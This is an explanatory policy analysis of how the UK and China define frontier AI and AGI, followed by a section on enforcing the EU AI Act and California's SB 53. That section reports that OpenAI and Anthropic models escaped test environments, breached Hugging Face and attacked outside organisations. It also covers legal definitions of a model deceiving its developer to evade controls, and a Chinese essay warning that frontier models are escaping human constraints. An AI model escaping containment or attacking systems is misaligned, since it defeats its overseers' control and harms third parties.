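According to press reports in 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a very profitable chatbot could meet this definition while a brilliant research system might not. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI.

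OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again in April 2026. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI would make revenue-share payments to Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The payments now run to 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total cap.

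## Frontier AI in the United Kingdom, from summit language to promised legislation

The British government has used the term "frontier AI" since 2023, but no duty or penalty in British law depends on it. Ministers used it to set the subject of an international summit, and officials use it to choose which models a state laboratory tests. Neither use needs an exact definition. If the laboratory tests a model that is arguably not at the frontier, it wastes some staff time, but a company fined under a frontier AI law could spend years in court arguing that the law didn't cover its model.

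### A taskforce, a summit and a definition

In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding, and in September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The old name, in the Stanford sense, covered any broad, adaptable model, however weak. The new name directed attention to the most capable models and matched the theme of the AI Safety Summit that the government was organising at Bletchley Park for November. The government could make this change without an act of Parliament, which it would have needed to narrow a statute in the same way.

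In a discussion paper published a week before the summit, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It did not yet have a rule that used this definition, and adopted it only "for the purposes of the Summit". The paper's publication page states that the paper "does not represent government policy". In an annex on future risks, the government calls the wording its "chosen definition" but again says the document is not a statement of policy.

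"Today's" could mean October 2023 or the day on which someone applies the definition. On the first reading, any model as good as GPT-4 was then still counts as frontier AI, including fairly small ones. On the second, GPT-4 itself stopped qualifying long ago. The government probably meant the second, since a frontier is supposed to move, but a court could not simply assume so.

The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit. It repeats most of the British definition and adds "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. It is unclear from the wording whether narrow AI must also match or exceed the most advanced models, and if so, at which tasks. A protein-design model, for example, would perform worse than any large chatbot at most tasks but much better at designing proteins. This ambiguity did no harm in a declaration that mainly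 promised cooperation and research, and it may even have made the declaration easier to sign.

### Who first wrote "match or exceed"

The British wording closely resembles earlier wording in the Frontier Model Forum's announcement of July 2023. The four founding companies described models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and whose abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The British version keeps the phrase about tasks exactly and changes "exceed" to "match or exceed". The government was also preparing the summit with some of the same companies, so it probably adapted their text, though this is an inference without a drafting record.

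The full phrase "match or exceed" seems to have entered this family of definitions with the British texts of autumn 2023. Article 3(64) of the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, came later, so the British texts could not have borrowed the phrase from the final Act. EU negotiators reached their compromise on 8 December, five weeks after the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and could have taken the phrase from the declaration. But they could also have adapted the companies' version themselves, and the phrase is ordinary English, so the timing does not establish that they borrowed it from the British texts.

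The American case is much clearer, because the Center for American Progress's 2026 definition of frontier models repeats 25 consecutive words from the 2023 discussion paper in quotation marks. Its source may have been a later document that had repeated the British text. The Center adds that the term is "a moving relative benchmark", so it reads "today's" as changing over time.

### From Bletchley to the King's Speech

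In February 2024 the Conservative government responded to a consultation on its plans for AI regulation. It now preferred the term "highly capable general-purpose AI", but kept "match or exceed" in the definition. It also added separate categories for highly capable narrow models and AI agents. Treating narrow models separately removed the difficulty in the Bletchley text.

The government also suggested that officials could identify the models a law covered by forecasting each model's capabilities from its training compute and from benchmark tests in areas of risk. This was the closest the government had come to an operative definition, but it gave no figures. It expected every country to need legislation eventually, once people understood the risks better.

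Three months later, Britain and South Korea held a second summit, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories used the British definition but covered "models or systems" and dropped the word "today's". CSIS counts 20 signatories and considers the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, probably because the companies helped negotiate them.

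The term "frontier AI" matters more in the Seoul text than in the Bletchley one, because the companies' promises apply only to frontier AI. Each company decides whether its own models qualify, so a signatory whose models are less capable than the leading ones could decide that none do and keep its promise without doing anything.

Labour won the election of July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Deniston, Edwards and Bond report in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The requirements would apply to those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Taken literally, "most powerful" could mean a single model. Labour's manifesto had mentioned a "handful of companies", which is a better guide to what the party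 intended, but a bill would still have needed a way to identify them.

| Text | Models described | What depended on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper, October 2023 | General-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced | The summit's agenda |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same, plus some narrow AI | Promises of cooperation |
| Consultation response, February 2024 | "Highly capable general-purpose AI", with separate categories for narrow models and agents | Ideas for a future law |
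| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced | Companies' voluntary promises |
| King's Speech, July 2024 | "The most powerful artificial intelligence models" | A promise to legislate |

### Testing without a boundary

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The second change narrowed its focus towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but did not specify which models it tests. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), one peer complained that the new name muddled two distinct concepts, safety and security.

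AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers language models from 2022 to October 2025 that "represent the frontier of AI capability" and are the most likely to be used in high-stakes applications. It also includes open-source models where relevant. Unlike the official definition, the selection criteria include likely use. This is sensible for research, because a model just behind the leaders may matter more if hospitals or banks adopt it.

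However, AISI depends on companies' consent. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to at Bletchley. The committee asked the next government to name those developers, which was about the strongest penalty available because they had no legal duty to allow testing.

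The UK was still negotiating access to models in October 2026. The AI minister told Parliament that the government had worked for several weeks with developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). AISI was by then evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The American role is a weakness in the British arrangement, because a developer's willingness to share a model may not be enough. It was still unclear that month whether companies taking part in the US government's classified review could share their models with foreign governments.

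### No frontier AI bill by December 2026

The government did not keep its 2024 promise in its next legislative programme. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reports that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. According to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the government instead put AI measures into reforms of particular sectors, along with powers to let businesses test new products in controlled conditions.

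In 2023 and again in 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority. The bill defined AI broadly and mentioned generative AI, but had no category for frontier models. Such bills lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, so the second version would have had to start again after May 2026.

Other peers have wanted to go further. The critic of AISI's new name also called for binding legislation "ahead of AGI or superintelligence", without explaining how Parliament would recognise either in time. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Such powers could work without a definition of superintelligence if their use depended on the danger a system posed.

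Ministers sounded more willing to legislate that autumn. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and described Britain as crossing the threshold into "the age of super intelligence". President Trump had ordered American agencies to use that phrase two weeks earlier, though the timing doesn't show that Narayan took it from him. In his written statement of the same day, Narayan referred to "frontier AI", "advanced AI" and "the most powerful AI models" without defining any of them. No British statute defines frontier AI or superintelligence either, so the choice of phrase had no legal effect.

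*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to regulate frontier AI. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

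### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government may still get some power over AI developers through a different bill. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. The details would come from consultation and secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in an act.

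*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece opposed to the clause, reads it much more broadly. In this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model.

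If Smith is right, coverage would depend on a model's customers rather than its capabilities. A modest model that schedules repairs at a power station could bring its developer within the bill, while a far more capable one with no such customers would fall outside it. The government would not need to define frontier AI, but it would have to define other terms. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions reporting of "near misses", which operators cannot report reliably until somebody decides what counts as one.

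Smith's reading is compatible with what Reynolds said in December, because a minister could oppose a general duty to test and still want a power to order tests for suppliers to essential services. Developers will have to wait for the secondary legislation to learn how far any such power extends. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

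### The case for waiting, and the reply

Reynolds mainly argues that Britain could lose access to the best models if it regulated them. He told the BBC that having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that removing AI risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin adds that officials fear a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American models. Losing it would matter because AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

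Britain does depend on foreign developers. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found 7 percent of model releases were delayed or withheld in the UK compared with the US, against 11 percent in the EU. Those figures give the government only modest support. Britain had delays without a frontier AI law, and the rate in the EU, which has the AI Act, was four percentage points higher. But the EU is a much larger market, so a company might accept rules there that would make it skip Britain.

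The most detailed criticism comes from *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company considers its model safe and the government does not. It lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any power to require access or stop a deployment. The first gap is that harms and acceptable levels of risk have not been defined, and a better definition of "frontier" would not define them.

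The committee accepts that most leading developers are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's rules similarly apply to models on its market wherever their developers are based. A sales rule would have less effect on open models, which people can download without buying anything.

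Britain's risk of losing access depends on what duty the law imposes. Leading developers already publish safety frameworks for California, so a British law requiring the same documents would give them little reason to leave. A power to hold back a model until AISI had tested it would give them more reason. Reynolds's argument is therefore reasonable against a testing law but fairly weak against a publication law. Either law would need to define the models it covers in a way that developers can apply before training, which "match or exceed" does not allow. The combination of compute and benchmarks that the government sketched in 2024 would be a more workable start.

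## China: rules for services, and a phrase that covers both AGI and general-purpose AI

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's for frontier models. They apply to services that companies offer to the public, however capable the model is, and some of the strictest duties depend on whether a service could influence public opinion. Capability terms appear in Chinese plans, speeches and essays, but no company's duties in China depend on those terms. One of them, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and foreign readers have drawn different conclusions from it.

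### Whom the Interim Measures cover

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They define the technology as models "that have the ability to generate content". This makes "generative AI" a capability term, but the capability it requires is very low. A small program that writes greeting-card verses meets the definition, while a chess program doesn't, however well it plays.

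Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt from the Measures if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company could therefore train the most capable model in the world, use it only for its own research and have no duties under the Measures. In California, the training run alone could make the same company a frontier developer. The location of training also makes no difference under the Measures, although Chinese developers have used a lot of computing abroad.

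The definition of a provider includes companies that offer a service through a programmable interface that other companies' software can call. The Measures don't settle who counts as "the public", so a company that sells access only to three hospitals might argue that it has no public service.

Most of the duties concern content and data. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", remove illegal content, label generated images and videos, and protect users' personal information. They must also use training data and "foundational models" from lawful sources. The Measures don't define "foundational model", which could matter to a company that builds its product on somebody else's model.

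A Shanghai case illustrates the harms that Chinese officials look for. In August 2025, prosecutors in Xuhui district found that a company's model would, on request, produce pictures of soldiers smoking, with tattoos or in revealing clothes. Zhong Yiming's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article on AI legislation in the newspaper *Procuratorial Daily*, describes the case. The model's general ability was irrelevant, since a fairly weak image generator could have produced the same pictures.

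According to Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in the article, the Measures are a departmental rule, issued by seven government agencies, and rank below a statute. Zeng says a court hearing a copyright dispute can use them to work out what care a developer should have taken, but not as the direct basis for deciding whether the developer infringed a right. Regulators can still issue warnings, demand corrections and suspend a service. If a service from outside the mainland breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably include blocking.

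Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the Measures the most important Chinese regulation for "general-purpose AI". The term reasonably describes the chatbots that prompted the Measures, but the Measures don't require a service to be general-purpose. They cover a public tool that only draws cartoons, which the EU's definition would probably exclude.

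### The trigger for a security assessment

Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

The Measures do not define the phrase but refer to "relevant state provisions". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018), which the regulator issued jointly with the police ministry, had already defined it in two parts. The first part lists services including forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreaming and "mini programs" (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat). The second part covers any other service that offers a channel for expressing public opinion or can mobilise the public "to carry out specific activities".

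This definition fits social media much better than it fits chatbots. Someone who talks only to a machine is not addressing the public, but a chatbot with millions of users could push them all towards the same protest or boycott, which looks like a capacity for mobilisation. The list doesn't help much either, because, taken literally, it would include a mini program that only translates menus.

| Product | Do the Interim Measures apply? | Does Article 17 apply? |
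|---|---|---|
| Highly capable model for in-house research only | No | No |
| Chatbot built into a social media app | Yes | Yes |
| Stand-alone chatbot open to anyone | Yes | Probably |
| Coding assistant open to anyone | Yes | Unclear |

Under the 2018 rules, a provider may also have to repeat the assessment after launch, for example if a "significant increase" in users changes the service's influence. The rules set no numerical threshold for this increase. Officials at the prefecture level or above can also require an assessment in other circumstances by giving written notice. A provider must report before launching a service or adding new technology to it, and otherwise within 30 working days.

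The trigger is clear enough for an ordinary consumer chatbot, which is probably covered, but vague for a specialised tool. Officials can resolve the doubt by written notice, which gives them a great deal of discretion. Unlike the AI Act's provisions on designation, the 2018 rules list no criteria for these notices. They let a cautious provider assess a borderline service itself or hire someone to do it, but officials may still ask for a new assessment or inspect the company.

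The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these assessments. It is aimed mainly at services that meet the Article 17 test. Providers must not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, and they must check again after collection. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks.

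These figures set a minimum quality for services the rules already cover, whereas the American and European compute thresholds determine which models are covered. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft the standard. Its American translators doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

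### One phrase, two translations

The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) combines *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, with *tongyong*, which means "general", "general-purpose" or "in common use". Unlike the English "AGI", it has no capital letters or familiar abbreviation to mark it as the name of a future technology.

GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* says the Chinese term can be translated, depending on context, as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It also cites the state-run *Economic Daily*, which defines the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition sets no level of performance, so it fits both a human-level machine and, more loosely, a good chatbot.

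CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the choice between "AGI" and "general purpose AI" in a note to one of its translations, where it uses "general purpose AI". CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the analysts William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, lists the Chinese term first among common misconceptions.

The phrase became important abroad after a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, in April 2023. The South China Morning Post translated the key passage as saying that China "should attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence" while paying attention to risks. An earlier article in the same newspaper, *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, described AGI as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". Readers could conclude that the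 Politburo was worried about AI that did not yet exist.

If the phrase is translated as "general-purpose AI", the Politburo was talking about products like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. This is probably the better reading, because the meeting was a regular quarterly one on social and economic policy, and Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* read the phrase as AGI and asked what would have to happen before China could declare that it had achieved it. There would be little reason to ask this if the Politburo meant a kind of product that was already on sale.

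A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* that seem to use the phrase in both senses. One heading refers to large models as an example of the technology, which suggests general-purpose AI, since large models already existed. Another item calls for exploring new paths to it, including brain-inspired AI and AI that acts through a robot's body, which makes more sense for AGI. Using one English term throughout a translation would misrepresent part of the document.

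Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates the phrase as AGI throughout. It traces local AGI initiatives back to 2020, reports that Shanghai had classified subfields of AGI by April 2025, and concludes that AGI has become an explicit policy goal. Some of these initiatives may well have aimed at AGI in the American sense, but the phrase in a local plan's title doesn't establish this, because a plan to subsidise chatbots could have the same title. The article also quotes President Xi Jinping's call at an April 2025 Politburo study session to "win the advantage" in AI. The official report, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), mentions only artificial intelligence in its headline and stresses self-reliance and applications.

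### The phrase in the five-year plan

The AGI reading is stronger for China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026. The plan's Chinese text, as reproduced in the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, encourages innovation in AI agents, robotics and other fields, and then calls for "exploring" the development path of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (探索通用人工智能发展路径). Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so they have little need to explore a path to them.

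The plan refers separately to "general-purpose large models", according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, which suggests that the sentence about exploring refers to something further off. Chinese usage at the time also suggests this. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, uses the ambiguous phrase alongside "super AI" to describe what people are enthusiastic about, before turning to superintelligence. The sentence in the plan could still mean exploring how best to develop the general-purpose AI that China has.

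Translation also affects claims about what is new. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a commenter on the post points out that the same Chinese phrase has been in the country's AI plans since 2017, and cites an article arguing that "general-purpose" was the better translation then. Both can be right only if the phrase changed meaning after 2017. Another commenter replies that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 document, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the five-year plan's priorities.

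Even if the drafters meant AGI, they gave it less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. AI Safety in China reads "exploring" as deliberately cautious, implying no date and no confidence in any one approach. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan focuses on getting businesses to use AI, and treats AI as a "general-purpose technology". Economists use that term for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. It does not refer to how general a particular model is.

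The ambiguity could affect US policy. Trivium reports that American policymakers are still arguing about Beijing's aims, and the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI is supposed to assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. If the committee's staff rely on English translations, they could count the same Chinese subsidy programme as either evidence of a race to AGI or ordinary support for chatbots. Translators could at least alert them to the ambiguity by printing the Chinese phrase next to the translation, as CSET does.

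### Three scholars' drafts, none of them law

China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, proposed drafting one in June 2023, and two groups of academics then published competing versions (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024, *Regulating AI in China*). Companies do not have to follow either version.

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its model AI law in August 2023. DigiChina's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), includes a note calling it an "unofficial scholars' draft". The Model Law would require permits for AI activities on a "negative list" and create a national AI office. It would also set separate duties for foundation models, including reports on social responsibility (Webster, 2023, *Analyzing an expert proposal for China's artificial intelligence law*). A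 later version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, keeps the negative list and combines licensing with a registry.

The second group, with members from several law schools, published its version, the Scholars' Draft, in March 2024. CSET translated it into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). The draft specifies when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

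Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and tiered. The comparison is useful but may not be neutral, since two of the paper's authors, Lingfeng Zhu and Yue Zhu, have the same names as contributors to version 3.0 of the Model Law.

A negative list in effect lets officials define which AI needs a permit. They could list "foundation models above a certain size", which would make permits depend on capability, or "AI for medical diagnosis", which would make them depend on use. A company would need to read the list to know whether it needed a permit. Tiers are similarly undefined until someone specifies how to assign a model to one. The Model Law comes closest to the EU's approach in its duties for foundation models.

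It is uncertain how far either text will shape an eventual law. In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster and Zhou), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation of the Model Law, called that draft the first step in what would probably be a long process. He recommended paying attention to its structure and the risks it addressed.

Zhejiang University published another expert draft in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that scholars see the draft as a response to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The complaint about pre-launch procedures would cover the assessment and filing that Article 17 requires.

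### Official guidance and plans for legislation

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which national standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, comes closest of any official Chinese text to a scale of capability. It suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and its level of intelligence, and it lists loss of human control as a risk. However, it gives no compute figure or test score to separate the levels of intelligence, and it is guidance without penalties.

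The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". The 2025 national standard has "security" in its own English title, but CSET's translators preferred "safety" because the standard is mostly about preventing accidents, not deliberate attacks. An American reader might therefore classify the standard as AI safety policy or as cybersecurity policy, depending on the translation.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, a statute in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says the new provisions give a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. The provisions may help agencies justify later rules, but they don't create a separate category, with its own duties, for more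 capable models.

Zhi defends China's habit of making narrow rules first and a general law later. He argues that AI uses differ so much between industries that a comprehensive law could end up as a set of empty principles. He also suggests moving the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years. That would give them more authority, but if legislators kept the present trigger, its vague wording would also become harder to amend.

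Draft measures on ethics reviews would cover some of the work that is exempt because it is not offered to the public. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* describes them as covering scientific and technological activities that may pose ethical risks to health, dignity, the environment or public order. A laboratory could need a review before it had a service to offer. The requirement would again depend on the risk of the activity, with no threshold for the model.

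In its May 2026 legislative plan, the State Council called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The national legislature's standing committee was more cautious in its own plan, listing such a law among projects for research and drafting, to be taken up when appropriate. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. She also promised rules on data, computing and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports.

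Life-cycle standards could apply to a model during training, before the Interim Measures do. But Wang gave no date for a bill and did not say which models it would cover. Articles 3 and 16 of the Interim Measures already call for regulating generative AI by "type and grade", so a tier for very capable models would have some precedent.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Two weeks after Wang's announcement, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an unusually strong warning. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, writes that "frontier models" (前沿模型) already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It does not define "frontier models" or "intelligence explosion".

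*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The translation is again disputed. In English, an "intelligence explosion" usually means AI that improves itself faster and faster. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, which could mean only that many good models appear at once. The rest of the sentence, about AI developing its own goals, supports the stronger reading. Some readers see the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

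The essay never uses the full phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It uses *tongyong* alone, once to call AI a general-purpose disruptive technology and once to describe open-source models in common use around the world. A search of Chinese documents for only the Chinese term for AGI would miss this warning but return many local plans to subsidise chatbots.

Qing Yuan also argues that traditional assessment methods can hardly predict what advanced AI agents will be able to do, so the target of regulation keeps changing. This is a serious problem for any law that applies above a fixed level of capability. The essay calls for safety "red lines", risk warnings and emergency plans, and for AI to stay under human control. It does not call for slower development or say how a regulator would recognise a frontier model.

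## How unclear terms affect enforcement

Chinese officials can settle whether a service needs a security assessment by sending its provider a written notice. European and American officials may have to defend their reading of a term in court. Before that, they have to establish that the law covers the model, obtain facts that often only the developer has, and prove that the developer broke a duty. An unclear term can delay a case at any of these stages.

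These laws have little enforcement record yet. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models only since 2 August 2026. As of 6 December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on what "general-purpose AI model", "systemic risk" or "frontier model" means in these laws. The first disputes have been about less prominent wording, such as what counts as being on the market and what a company promised in its own safety policy.

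### Deciding that the law covers a model

The compute thresholds have mostly worked for the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and neither seems to have argued publicly that its best models are too weak for the upper tier.

The EU's first dispute over the AI Act's coverage is about when the Act starts to apply to a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks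 whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that although the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so its breach would qualify.

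*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission statement to Tech Policy Press that takes a broader position, under which upper-tier duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, a developer can breach the Act before anything escapes. The official's version is easier to reconcile with the exemption, though the exemption contains no rule that an accident ends it. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which poorly describes an escape.

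The Commission may have a better argument based on the word "model". Its guidelines treat everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model. If an escaped version shared its main training run with a product already on sale, the Commission could say that the model was already on the market. This could matter because the Hugging Face incident involved both GPT-5.6 and unreleased models, according to a news report cited in a letter from state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers would presumably answer that an unreleased version is a different model, and the Act doesn't define "model".

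California had a similar gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that State Senator Scott Wiener considers this a mistake. The likely reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. It includes loss of control of a frontier model only if that causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company normally causes neither. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The 10^26 threshold for a frontier model did not help bring the hack under the law.

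### Obtaining the facts

Training compute is easy to verify only with the developer's records. In the EU, providers must document the computing resources they used and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the AI Office can use in turn. It can request documents and information (Article 91). It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92). It can also require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

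The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers in the upper tier had to answer additional questions. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to a report Soares links to. By mid-October the office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In the requests, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

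An unclear definition could cause trouble even at this early stage, because Article 91 applies to providers of GPAI models. A company could refuse to answer by denying that its model was general-purpose. The AI Office would then have to show that the model was covered before it could get the information it needed to show this. Refusing would be risky, since the Commission can fine a provider for not answering, but a company with a specialised model near the 10^23 figure might do it anyway.

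The AI Office also has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030. Outsiders can help a little. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model.

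California gets less information automatically. The report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model covers details such as intended uses, but not training compute. If a developer did not disclose a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the state would have to suspect something and ask, which it can do by subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, about a month after opening a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

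### Proving a breach: the Midas Project's allegation

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state may end up enforcing the company's own wording. The first prominent allegation under the law, in February 2026, was about such wording.

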